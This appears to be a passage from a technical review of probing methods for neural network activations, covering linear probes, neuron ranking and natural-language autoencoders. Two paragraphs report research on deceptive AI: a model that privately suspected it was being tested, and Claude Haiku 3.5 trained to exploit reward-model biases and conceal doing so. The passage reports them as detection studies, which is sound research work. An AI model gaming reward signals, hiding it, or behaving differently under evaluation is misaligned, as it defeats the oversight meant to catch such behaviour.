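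$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\ \sum_{k=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_i(\ell_k \mid h_k)$$

where $p_i$ comes from the observer trained on the first $t_i$ examples. Here is an invented example with 800 labels and two silhouettes:

| Labels sent | Observer trained on | Bits, silhouette A | Bits, silhouette B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | nothing | 100 | 100 |
| 101 to 200 | first 100 | 40 | 90 |
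| 201 to 400 | first 200 | 40 | 120 |
| 401 to 800 | first 400 | 80 | 80 |
| Total | | 260 | 390 |

In the last block, the observer predicts equally well from both silhouettes, at 0.2 bits per label. An ordinary comparison of trained observers would call them equal. The description length is 130 bits shorter for A because the observer learned the property from far fewer examples. (In another version of the method, Alice sends the observer's weights themselves, and pays more the further and the more precisely they depart from a default distribution.)

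Belinkov reports that description length exposed differences between observers on control tasks, but that it still depends on the observer and its dataset. It also needs a baseline. If a property is easy to compute from the input, and the activations preserve the input in a convenient form, the code will be short even though the network did nothing to compute the property. Pimentel and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy for a range of observers from simple to complex, so that readers can see how much complexity each gain in accuracy required.

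The complexity of the probe can matter less when the goal is to compare representations. Belinkov cites a few studies in which complex probes scored higher than simple ones, but the ranking of the representations was the same.

### Are properties stored as directions?

A researcher can safely use only linear observers if networks store everything linearly. The idea that they do is known as the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counts 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many of them assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method.

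The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent every feature they use as a direction in activation space. In published counterexamples, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B place the days of the week around a circle, several language models place numbers on a spiral, and a small recurrent network stores a token's place in the sequence in concentric shells. The weak form holds that networks represent some features linearly. Plenty of evidence supports it, including linear representations of sentiment, the latitude and longitude of places, and political leaning. But Lee and colleagues object that no counterexample could refute the weak form, because anyone can reply that the feature in question wasn't one of the "some".

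When activations lie in a curved arrangement, whether a linear observer can detect a property depends on the property as well as on the shape. Suppose an observer reads the two dimensions in which the seven days lie on a circle. A straight line cuts a circle at no more than two points, so a linear observer can separate any unbroken run of days from the rest. It can detect "is Monday" and "is at the weekend" perfectly, but not "is Monday, Wednesday or Friday". No line can separate two concentric rings, but a quadratic observer can do so by computing the squared distance from the centre.

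A linear observer can miss a property even if the activations linearly encode everything that determines it. The clearest example is a network trained on records of the board game Othello, which Lee and colleagues describe. Linear probes trained to tell white stones from black ones scored only 62 to 75 percent, but probes trained to tell the stones of the player to move from the opponent's reached 99 percent at the fourth of seven layers. A stone is white if it belongs to the player to move and White is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and Black is to move. Colour therefore depends on ownership and turn in the same way that XOR depends on its two inputs, and XOR is not a linear function.

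Mathematical results show why training a network to predict the next token encourages linear structure in its last layer, but they don't cover the earlier layers where researchers usually test the hypothesis. In experiments, linear probes tend to work best in the middle layers, and most of the nonlinear cases come from the last one. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch between theory and experiment as an open problem. Another open problem is why only certain properties become linear. For pairs of related things, one factor seems to be how often they appear together in the training data. Researchers found linear relations between countries and capitals, which often appear together, but not between companies and their chief executives.

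Lee and colleagues propose to replace the general hypothesis with specific claims about one model, one layer, one feature and one distribution of inputs. Their definition says that a feature $y$ is linearly represented if

$$\text{there are } W, b \text{ such that } \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(W h + b,\ y)\right] \le \varepsilon$$

where $\ell$ is a loss and $\varepsilon$ the largest loss allowed. This is very close to linear denotation, with $\varepsilon$ in the role of the threshold. The main difference is that the weights only have to exist, whereas Allen also requires training to find them, which logistic regression fails to do in the four-input XOR example.

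Zhou and Srikumar tried to test for linear separation without choosing a classifier. Their method merges nearby examples with the same label into clusters, as long as no cluster overlaps one with a different label. If the number of clusters equals the number of labels, a linear classifier can fit the data. For 17 parts of speech, four of five representations gave exactly 17 clusters. The fifth, from the language model RoBERTa-large, gave 1,487, but a linear classifier using that representation still fitted 99.97 percent of the training examples. A yes-or-no test of separability can therefore exaggerate a difference that hardly affects performance.

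### Why linear observers, and why stop there

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* gives a reason to use linear observers that doesn't rely on the linear representation hypothesis. For example, one activation in a network's last hidden layer might indicate check. If we multiply the layer's activations by an invertible matrix and change the output weights to undo this, the network gives the same outputs, but there may no longer be a single activation that indicates check. A linear observer can still detect check with new weights, but an and-gate or a cut-off on one neuron may stop working.

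Conversely, the paper proves that, under certain conditions, if two networks with linear output layers give identical scores for every input, their last hidden activations are related by such a mixing, possibly with a constant shift. A kind of observer meant to reveal what a representation contains should therefore work equally well after any mixing. The only families of scoring functions that do this with a finite number of adjustable coefficients are polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear observers are degree 1 and quadratic observers are degree 2.

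This is an argument against reading too much into individual neurons, but *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* proves the result only for the activations just before the output. Inside a network, a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so mixing the neurons' sums before the ReLU would usually change what the network computes. This gives more reason to think individual neurons are meaningful in those layers.

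The theorem doesn't favour degree 1 over degree 2 either, but degree 1 needs far fewer coefficients. With 4,096 activations, a linear observer has 4,097 coefficients and a full quadratic one has about 8.4 million. Some properties need even higher degrees. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, points on a circle had labels that alternated between yes and no, with $N$ changes in each direction. For every $N$ from 2 to 8, polynomials of degree $N-1$ were at chance, and polynomials of degree $N$ scored at least 0.985. So a property that fails a linear test may need only degree 2, or it may need a much higher degree.

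### Chains of linear observers

Allen suggests handling such properties with a chain of linear observers. The researcher first uses linear observers to find denotations of simple properties in the object model. The next linear observer takes the activations of these observers as input and learns a more complex property, and so on.

If each observer passes on its raw weighted sum, the chain achieves nothing. Let the first observers compute $Vh + c$ and the last one apply weights $w$ and a bias $b$. Then

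$$w^\top(Vh + c) + b = (V^\top w)^\top h + (w^\top c + b)$$

which is again a single linear observer of $h$. The chain gains power only if the early observers apply a cut-off or another nonlinear function. For XOR, one observer can answer yes if $a + b > 0.5$, meaning that at least one neuron is 1, and another if $a + b > 1.5$, meaning that both are. A last observer subtracts the second answer from the first. This gives XOR exactly, and the chain is an MLP with two hidden neurons.

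As a function, a chain is just a nonlinear observer, so the information argument applies to it in full. Unlike in an ordinary MLP, the researcher trains each hidden neuron on its own labelled property and can test each one separately. If "at least one is 1" and "both are 1" each pass a linear test, the activations supply those two properties, and the chain only subtracts the second from the first. An ordinary MLP doesn't show which part of the computation comes from the object model and which from the observer. But to train a chain, the researcher has to guess useful intermediate properties and label data for all of them.

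*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* reports an experiment on grammar in which one observer takes the scores of others as input. The researchers trained 30 linear probes on single tokens and applied each to a subject and a verb. They then trained another observer on the 60 scores to predict whether the two words agree in number. Across three sizes of the language model Pythia, a linear observer had an AUROC of 0.733 to 0.755, while a quadratic one built from a product of two weighted sums had 0.901 to 0.955. A full quadratic did worse than the product, at 0.819 to 0.872, because it overfitted.

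The paper presents this as a case where quadratic probes help, but it is also a clear case of an observer computing the property itself. To avoid revealing which sentence a word came from, the researchers paired subjects with verbs from different sentences. The language model never read the two words together, so its activations can't contain the result of comparing them. The activations contain information about each word, such as whether it is singular, and the probe compares the words by multiplying their activations.

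### Language models as observers

All these observers need a labelled dataset for each property, but a language model that accepts activations as part of its prompt can answer questions about many properties in words. Li and colleagues compare two methods. Patchscopes needs no training when the observer is a copy of the object model. It inserts the activations of one token into the copy while the copy processes a prompt such as "What is the name of the city?" Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the observer on question-and-answer pairs about activations, and inserts the activations of all tokens at one layer. Karvonen and colleagues use the name "activation oracles" for observers trained to answer such questions, and found that they answer better if they are first trained to reconstruct text from activations.

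Activation oracles can only learn from questions whose answers somebody already knows. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this at Anthropic with two language models. A verbaliser receives the activations $h$ at one token position and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. A reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the activations. Training reduces the error

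$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstruction. Both models start as copies of the object model, and first learn from summaries of text that another language model wrote. Without this step, some early runs produced garbled text that the reconstructor could nevertheless decode. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction. The fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activations and 1 for perfect reconstruction, rose from 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries to between 0.6 and 0.8.

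Nobody tells the verbaliser which property to look for, so a researcher using it as an observer has to check whether its descriptions mention the property. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for "the model suspects that it is being tested". They applied the verbaliser to 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and flagged the response if any description indicated such a suspicion. This flagged two ordinary coding sessions (4 percent), both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5 percent of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own text.

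In another experiment, AI agents had to find out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. The model's developers had trained it on invented documents about the biases of reward models, which score answers during training, and then trained it to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. Agents with the verbaliser could find the cause without seeing the training data. Agents hadn't reliably been able to do this with earlier tools.

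An observer that writes fluent text can easily seem to read more from activations than it does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their verbaliser makes many false claims about the input and that training doesn't reduce the rate. Its claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than details, or when they recurred at several token positions. Activation oracles trained on the same model had similar problems, and rewording a question could shift their scores by 10 percent.

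### Answering from the reconstructed text

The observer's correct answers may not come from anything the object model computed. The activations contain much of the input text, so the observer could recover the text and answer the question from its own knowledge. The information argument therefore becomes a practical problem when the observer is powerful enough to do this.

Li and colleagues tested this on questions about facts, such as the currency of a country mentioned in the input. They compared each method with the same language model given only the text and the question. These are the shares of correct answers, averaged over six types of question:

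| Object model | Patchscopes | LIT | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

Reading the activations gave no advantage on average. An ordinary copy of Llama, answering from input text rebuilt from Llama's activations, matched LIT's average of 0.64, although LIT did better on the two types of question about athletes. So these benchmarks can't show that an observer detects the object model's knowledge.

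To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues trained an object model on biographies of invented people with invented favourite foods, drinks and games. Neither method got any answers right. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the activations may not have contained the answers in a readable form. In a larger version of the experiment, a logistic regression probe was right only 18 to 38 percent of the time, even though each question had at most ten possible answers.

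A more convincing experiment reversed the setup, so that the observer had learned about the invented people and the object model hadn't. LIT answered correctly 27 percent of the time on average, compared with 24 percent when both models had learned about the people. Patchscopes scored 37 and 35 percent. Li and colleagues argue that a faithful observer should score zero when the object model knows nothing. Guessing would score higher than that, because there are so few possible answers. But the scores didn't fall when the object model lacked the knowledge, so they can't be measuring that knowledge.

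Natural language autoencoders have some protection against this. The description is too short to reproduce the long texts used in training, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it sometimes quotes the input word for word. They also added a vector associated with being tested to the activations. This led to more flagged responses on all six evaluations, and subtracting the vector led to fewer. The prompts stayed the same, so the verbaliser wasn't just inferring from the prompt that this was a test.

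The audit of Claude Haiku 3.5 is harder to interpret. The verbaliser began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights contained knowledge of the invented documents. When it described an activation as a case of "known reward model biases", that knowledge may have come from the activation or from the verbaliser. The difference hardly matters to an auditor, since both have the same origin, but it matters a great deal when claiming that the activation denotes the property. There is some evidence that the activations contributed. Verbalisers trained on a later layer named specific biases but not reward models, and an earlier study of the same model using a different method had also found no sign of the concept in later layers.

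## Finding the positions that denote a property

A researcher has to choose both the kind of observer and the silhouette it reads. Even a small network has too many silhouettes to test them all. Allen's chess network has 384 neurons and 384 × 383 / 2 = 73,536 pairs of neurons, which a fast linear observer could work through. But it has about $1.7 \times 10^{19}$ sets of ten neurons, and $2^{384}$ silhouettes altogether, a number with 116 digits.

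The practical question is which silhouette of $k$ positions performs best, for some small $k$. The size has to be limited because, with most kinds of observer, the whole network can do at least as well as any part of it. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, note that finding these positions is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time as the network grows. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, used a solver that can prove its choice optimal, but only for small $k$ and after a quick filter had removed most of the neurons. Researchers usually score every position and test only sets from the top of the ranking.

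### What counts as a position in a language model

Texts differ in length, so researchers usually take as positions either the values at the last token or each value's average over all tokens. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, used both. They trained a separate linear probe at every layer of several language models to detect concepts such as ambition and envy in short passages. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers of 4,096 values, the last token alone has 131,072 positions. The probes on the last token scored well above chance at every layer, but close to 50 percent on the embeddings that enter the first layer. These embeddings depend only on the last token itself, which is typically a full stop.

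Averaging over tokens makes the result less specific. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a neuron's high average activation on French texts doesn't show whether it responds to all French words or only to French nouns.

Sparse autoencoders provide another kind of position. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild a layer's activations from a much longer list of numbers called features, of which only a few are above zero for any one token. In the basic version, feature $i$ is

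$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(v_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

where $h$ is the list of activations and the SAE learns $v_i$ and $b_i$. The hope is that each feature has a single meaning even when the neurons are polysemantic. A silhouette of one feature isn't comparable to a silhouette of one neuron, however, because the feature is computed from the whole layer. In Allen's terms, the researcher has either added the SAE to the object model or used it as the first layer of the observer.

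Reducing the number of inputs to a probe doesn't always select positions. Abdelwahab and colleagues used principal component analysis, which replaces the activations with a few weighted sums chosen to capture as much of their variation as possible. Their probes kept good accuracy with fewer than 80 coefficients, but each sum combines all 4,096 activations.

### Scoring the positions

The simplest way to rank the positions is to train a linear observer on all of them and sort them by the absolute value of their weights. The researcher then keeps the positions at the top, which is roughly how Allen's heat map led to the two chess neurons.

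A penalty on the weights can do part of the selection during training. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, used a combination called the elastic net:

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -\sum_j \log p(\ell_j \mid h_j) + \lambda_1 \sum_i |w_i| + \lambda_2 \sum_i w_i^2$$

The first term is the usual log loss. The second penalizes each weight at a constant rate $\lambda_1$, however small the weight is, so a weight stays at zero unless moving it away from zero reduces the log loss at a faster rate than $\lambda_1$. With a large enough $\lambda_1$, most weights are exactly zero. The third term barely penalizes small weights, so it shrinks weights without removing them and tends to spread weight across neurons that carry the same information.

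Greedy search builds up a silhouette one position at a time. The researcher tests every neuron alone and keeps the best, then tests every pair that contains this neuron and keeps the best pair, and so on. Choosing ten of 384 neurons this way takes 384 + 383 + … + 375 = 3,795 tests. A method by Torroba Hennigen and colleagues makes the tests cheap by fitting a bell-shaped distribution to all the activations once for each label. The distribution for any subset then follows directly, without new training. (Antverg and Belinkov write that greedy ranking with an ordinary linear probe would mean retraining it 768! times for 768 neurons. It would actually take 768 + 767 + … + 1 = 295,296 trainings, which is still a lot.)

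The difference in class means needs no observer at all. If $a_{ij}$ is the activation at position $i$ for input $j$, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of inputs with and without the property, the score is

$$r_i = \left|\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{j:\,\ell_j=1} a_{ij} - \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{j:\,\ell_j=0} a_{ij}\right|$$

Comparing average activations is fast even for a million positions. But a neuron scores zero if its averages for inputs with and without the property match, even if it is moderately active for inputs with the property and either silent or very active for the others. Scoring each position by its mutual information with the label avoids this problem.

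### From a ranking to a silhouette

A ranking doesn't determine how many positions are needed, so Durrani and colleagues first train an observer on all the neurons and record its accuracy. They then train a new observer on the top 1 percent, and keep adding 1 percent and retraining until the accuracy is within a chosen margin of the original. For parts of speech in BERT, 400 of 9,984 neurons gave an accuracy of 95.86 percent, compared with 96.04 percent for all of them. The smaller observer was also less able to memorise words, with a selectivity of 31.7, compared with 14.5 for the observer trained on all the neurons.

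The number of neurons depends heavily on the margin. For a more detailed grammatical task, BERT needed 1,500 neurons with a margin of half a percentage point and 698 with a margin of two. (A set found this way can still contain neurons it doesn't need.)

Retraining the observer at each step is essential. Durrani and colleagues also kept the top 20 percent of BERT's neurons and set the others to zero without retraining the observer, and its accuracy on parts of speech fell to 90.16 percent. The retrained observer did better with a fifth as many neurons, because its weights no longer relied on missing activations. Definition 2.1 likewise concerns what an observer can do when trained on the silhouette alone.

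Gurnee and colleagues use a method they call adaptive thresholding. They train a probe on 256 neurons, drop those with the smallest weights, and retrain, repeating until one neuron is left. They report F1 on held-out data for each number of neurons.

### How rankings go wrong

Suppose neuron $p$ has an average activation of 12 for inputs with the property and 10 for the others, with a standard deviation of 20 in both groups. Neuron $q$ averages 0.5 and 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. The difference in class means is 2 for $p$ and 0.4 for $q$, so $p$ ranks higher by that measure. But the difference is a tenth of a standard deviation for $p$ and four standard deviations for $q$. If the activations follow normal distributions, the AUROC is 0.53 for $p$ and 0.998 for $q$.

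Weights have the opposite bias and understate the importance of neurons with large activations, which need only small weights to have the same influence. A penalty on weight size is lower for small weights, so these neurons are more likely to keep nonzero weights, even though those weights look unimportant. Putting all positions on a common scale before ranking them corrects for this. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) does so by dividing each feature by its average nonzero value before comparing class means.

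Correlated neurons cause a different problem. Suppose ten neurons have identical, highly informative activations, and another neuron is less informative. Only the sum of the ten copies' weights affects the observer's answers. If the best sum is 3, a squared penalty leads to a weight of about 0.3 for each copy, and the weaker neuron, with a weight of 1, ranks above all ten. An absolute-value penalty is the same however the 3 is divided into positive weights, so training may give one copy the full weight. A researcher might then conclude that the other nine carry no information. Gurnee and colleagues warn that sparse probes can miss redundant neurons for this reason. Dropping neurons gradually helps to keep at least one copy, since the remaining copies' weights grow as others are removed. Ranking by the difference in class means puts all ten copies at the top, so the top ten positions may contain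 no more information than one of them.

Two neurons can also be informative only in combination. Here is an invented example. Half of the inputs have a property, with label $y = 1$ if an input has it and 0 otherwise. Neuron $b$ takes a random whole number from 0 to 9 that has nothing to do with the property. Neuron $a$ is equal to $b + y$. A third neuron, $e$, is active for 70 percent of the inputs with the property and 30 percent of the others, independently of $b$. These are the best accuracies a linear observer can reach:

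| Silhouette | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| $\{a\}$ | 0.55 |
| $\{b\}$ | 0.50 |
| $\{e\}$ | 0.70 |
| $\{e, a\}$ | 0.73 |
| $\{e, b\}$ | 0.70 |
| $\{a, b\}$ | 1.00 |

Greedy search picks $e$ first and then $a$, a pair with an accuracy of 0.73. The best pair is $\{a, b\}$, because $a - b$ equals the label. Greedy search adds $b$ at the next step here, but in a real network it could add many mildly informative neurons before $b$. Ranking neurons by the difference in class means would put $b$ last, because its difference is zero. A lightly penalised linear observer of all three neurons does give $a$ and $b$ large weights of opposite sign, but this method also fails for an XOR pair like the one in the four-input example.

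### The best of many silhouettes

As with repeated training runs, the best of many silhouettes can score well by chance. Suppose that none of the 73,536 pairs of chess neurons carries any information about a property that half of the boards have. A researcher gives each pair an observer and reports the highest accuracy. If the scores were independent, the best pair would typically score about 0.71 on 100 test boards and 0.57 on 1,000. The scores of overlapping pairs are not independent, which reduces the effect somewhat but doesn't remove it.

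Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive a bound for a similar search, in which the neuron is fixed and the researcher looks for the concept that fits it best. The same argument works when the property is fixed and the researcher searches through $N$ silhouettes, as long as each one's observer was trained on other data. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the accuracies measured on $n$ inputs all differ from the true ones by at most

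$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 10,000 test boards and a $\delta$ of 5 percent, this gives:

| Silhouettes searched | Largest error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 |
| 384 (all single neurons) | 0.022 |
| 73,536 (all pairs) | 0.027 |
| $2^{384}$ (all silhouettes) | 0.116 |

The error grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of $N$. With only 100 boards, however, the bound for pairs is 0.27.

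The usual protection is to train observers on one part of the data, choose the silhouette on a second, and measure the chosen silhouette once on a third. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) follows this rule when comparing methods. It chooses the best method by validation score, reports that method's test score, and warns that choosing the best of many SAEs by test score could make SAEs appear better than the alternatives when they aren't. The smallest $k$ that passes the threshold is also chosen by score, so it too needs to be tested on fresh data.

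The ranking itself shouldn't use the test data. If a researcher ranks 9,984 pure-noise neurons on all 100 labelled inputs and then cross-validates an observer on the top ten, the observer should score above 0.8, because those ten neurons happen to match the labels in this sample, including the labels in each test fold. *Beyond SAEs* ranks features on the training split only.

When there isn't enough data for three parts, a shuffled-label baseline can account for the search if it repeats the whole search. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) uses mutual information to score every pair of a neuron and a medical concept in TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables, here hospital emergency records. With 4,608 neurons and up to 660 diagnosis codes, there are up to about three million pairs. The method shuffles the labels, recomputes all the scores and records the highest,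 then repeats this many times. A real score is significant only if it is higher than nearly all of these maximum scores. After this correction, fewer than 1 percent of the neurons were significantly associated with a concept and also specialised in it.

Sparse probes on the same data missed the most specialised neurons, and Knauer and colleagues conclude that finding them requires an exhaustive search. But sparse probes select neurons that together predict a concept well, not neurons that respond to little else. The exhaustive search covers only single neurons, so it can't find pairs that are informative only in combination.

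Testing on held-out data protects against chance results, but not against a dataset that leaves out important inputs. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to compound words such as "social security" but not to either word in another phrase. They found many single neurons that separated these examples almost perfectly, but on a much larger body of text the same neurons also fired for a wide variety of unrelated phrases. Another neuron detected titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were mostly section headings, which were too rare among the negative examples to affect the score. Searching through thousands of neurons makes such errors more likely, because one of them may well happen to suit the particular negative examples the researcher collected.

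### Good observers with bad rankings

One ranking method can lead to higher accuracy than another without finding better neurons, because each method usually comes with its own observer, which may be responsible for the difference. Antverg and Belinkov tested this by swapping the observers. They predicted grammatical attributes such as tense, number and gender from multilingual BERT, which has 768 neurons per layer. Nine languages, 13 attributes and three layers gave only 156 configurations because not every language has every attribute.

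They compared three ways of ranking neurons: by the weights of a linear probe, by the greedy search with Gaussian distributions, and by the difference in class means. They also reversed each ranking, so that the supposedly worst neurons came first, and added a random order. They then gave the top neurons from each of the seven orders to both a linear classifier and the Gaussian classifier from the greedy search.

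In almost half of the configurations, every ranking beat the random order and every reversed ranking did worse, as expected. In the others, a good classifier with a bad ranking beat a poor classifier with a good one. Sometimes the Gaussian classifier did better with neurons from a random or reversed ranking than the linear classifier did with its best neurons. Antverg and Belinkov attribute this to the Gaussian classifier memorising words, because it had lower selectivity than the linear classifier. In other configurations, the activations didn't follow bell-shaped distributions, the Gaussian classifier failed, and the linear classifier beat it even when using neurons from a reversed ranking.

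Rankings are easier to compare when they are tested with the same classifier. For small sets, the linear classifier was more accurate with neurons chosen by greedy search than with those chosen by its own weights. For larger sets, it was more accurate with the neurons chosen by its weights. This is consistent with a weakness of greedy search, which considers every possible set of one neuron but a shrinking share of the possible sets as they get larger.

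In all 156 configurations, the top-100 lists from the three rankings had more neurons in common than the 1.7 expected by chance. When neurons were ranked by the difference in class means, the lists for grammatical number in Spanish and French shared 70 neurons, compared with 13 expected by chance. This ranking usually did worse than the other two in the probing tests, but changing the neurons it selected had the most effect on the model's choice of words.

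### Sparse autoencoder features in practice

Ranking by probe weight seems to work better for SAE features than for the residual stream. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) trained linear probes on both to detect sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. In the residual stream, the weights clustered near zero without outliers, so the ranking had no obvious cutoff. With SAE features, a few weights were large and the rest were near zero, which gave a shorter list, but the SAE probe was less accurate.

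Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether probes trained on SAE features outperform probes trained on the original activations. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence implies another. For each task, they ranked the features of Gemma-2-9B's SAEs by how much their mean activation differed between the two classes, then trained logistic regression on the top 16 or 128. They compared these SAE probes with five ordinary kinds of probe on the original activations. With ample, balanced and correctly labelled data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes to the set from which the best was chosen slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also didn't help when examples were few, the property was rare or labels were wrong, and they often did worse than the baseline logistic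 regression when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts.

A ranking can pick up irrelevant features. In a task that involved detecting the phrase "living room", the top eight features included one for mentions of living rooms and one for objects used in scientific experiments, according to automatically generated descriptions. When Kantamneni and colleagues tested the probes on altered texts, the probe that used only the living room feature had an AUROC 0.024 higher than the probe that used all eight.

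Adding features can also help, even for an and-gate, which needs all of them to be active. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that for pictures of the tench, a fish, the F1 rose from 0.446 with one SAE feature to 0.768 with five. For one-star Yelp reviews, three features raised it only from 0.541 to 0.590. In very sparse SAEs, the F1 typically fell as features were added, because different features responded to different examples of the concept and few examples activated them all.

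None of these scores measures how much the search contributed. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests this by comparing 20 features chosen by mutual information with 20 active features chosen at random. If the random features do nearly as well, the information is so widespread that there is little reason to say that the selected ones in particular denote the property.

### Calibrated concept profiles

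*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) builds a more careful procedure on the difference in class means and measures how much the result would vary with different prompts. This single-author preprint covers one model, OpenCoder-1.5B, which writes code and has 147,456 neurons in its 24 layers. The properties are Python constructs such as the `for` loop. Wilam built prompts for 188 constructs and analysed the 169 for which the relevant word becomes the same token in most prompts.

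Each construct has two sets of prompts, and a third set serves all of them:

- Set A contains the construct in its proper role, such as a working `for` loop.
- Set B contains the same word in another role, for example "for" inside a comment or a name.
- Set C is ordinary code, generated without regard to any construct.

A program generates the prompts and draws everything else, such as variable names, nesting and length, at rates taken from 253,398 real Python files. For each neuron, Wilam records the activation $x$ at the construct's first token and expresses it relative to the neuron's mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$ on set C. The neuron's entry in the profile is the difference between the averages for A and B:

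$$z = \frac{x - \mu_0}{\sigma_0}, \qquad \text{entry} = \bar z_A - \bar z_B$$

An entry of 2 means that the neuron's activation is two of its usual standard deviations higher on a real loop than on the word "for" elsewhere. Since a neuron's usual activations depend on the type of token and how far into the prompt it is, Wilam calculates $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ separately for 20 groups of tokens defined by these two factors. The 5 percent of neurons with the largest entries (7,373 neurons) are the construct's carriers.

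To find out how much of a profile is noise, Wilam draws sets A and B twice, with 720 prompts per set each time. The distance between the two profiles is the noise unit:

$$d = \sqrt{2(1 - \cos\theta)}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the profiles as lists of numbers. The median cosine was 0.986. The two draws use the same eight basic forms of each construct, so $d$ leaves out the variation from choosing other forms, and Wilam resamples the forms to get wider intervals.

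Two null tests check that the profile isn't an artefact of the calculation. One shuffles the labels A and B among the prompts, and the other compares two halves of the same set. Across 31 constructs, the median ratio of the real profile to the 95th percentile of the null profiles was 10.7 for the shuffled labels and 12.8 for the split halves. The smallest ratio was 6.0.

Overlaps between sets of carriers have both a chance level and a ceiling. Two random sets of 5 percent share 5 percent of their members. Two draws for the same construct show how much agreement to expect at best, which for the `for` loop is 0.872. So even with hundreds of prompts, about one carrier in eight changes when the prompts are redrawn. Here are the main comparisons for "for" at the end of the model's main training:

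| Sets of carriers compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Two random sets | 0.05 |
| `for` in a loop and in a comprehension (a way to build a list in one line) | 0.25 to 0.27 |
| Indented and unindented `for` loops, which start with different tokens | 0.49 |
| `for` loops, two draws | 0.87 |

The carriers therefore depend on both the token and its role. Ordinary probes don't show this dependence. Linear probes that separated set A from set B had a median accuracy of about 0.999 throughout training, and probes for the two roles of "for" also scored near the maximum. These scores are too close to the maximum to rank constructs or show how they change. The median was 0.653 in the residual stream before training, so the high scores reflect something the model learned.

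Wilam also claims that probes don't identify which neurons carry a property. The accuracy of a probe on a whole layer doesn't identify them, but weight rankings and sparse probes do, and Wilam doesn't compare the carriers with the neurons these methods find. Wilam also doesn't train an observer on the carriers alone, so the results don't establish, for any threshold, that a set of carriers denotes its construct.

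The choice of carriers also depends on the set-up. When Wilam used fewer kinds of place to calculate $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$, the new carriers had a median overlap of 0.73 to 0.87 with the original ones, in most cases lower than the overlap between two draws of the prompts. Changing the mixture of variable names, lengths and so on moved the profiles by a median of 2.34 noise units. For eight constructs, including the `for` loop, the other statements nearby differ between sets A and B by more than Wilam's limit. Correcting this for the `for` loop moved its profile by 2.95 noise units but made little difference to which neurons were carriers.

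Finally, Wilam set the carriers' activations to zero and measured the model's log loss at places where the construct's grammar determines the next token, which was possible for 16 constructs. At the end of training, zeroing the carriers increased the loss by a median of 0.40 nats more than zeroing random neurons did, which corresponds to lowering the probability of the right token by about a third. The increase was above the random average for 14 of the 16 constructs, but it exceeded the increase from every one of the 320 random sets for only eight.

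Random neurons are a weak comparison here. The carriers of the `for` loop tend to carry many other constructs too, so removing them may make the model worse at Python in general. Removing the carriers of a different construct would be a better control.

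## When one property has several denotations

A search usually stops at the first silhouette that passes the threshold, but others may pass too. Allen notes that one network can contain several denotations of the same property. One may contain another, two may overlap, or they may share no positions. A single silhouette can also denote several properties, each with its own threshold.

### Minimal denotations

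Most nested denotations are trivial. Suppose a network has $n$ neurons, $k$ of them each denote a property alone, and the others carry no information about it. If the observer can ignore inputs, a silhouette denotes the property whenever it contains at least one of the $k$ neurons. There are $2^{n-k}$ silhouettes that contain none of them, so the number that denote the property is

$$2^n - 2^{n-k} = 2^n\left(1 - 2^{-k}\right)$$

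This is three quarters of all silhouettes for $k = 2$ and 99.9 percent for $k = 10$. In a network the size of Allen's, two such neurons would give about $3 \times 10^{115}$ denotations, nearly all of which would include irrelevant neurons.

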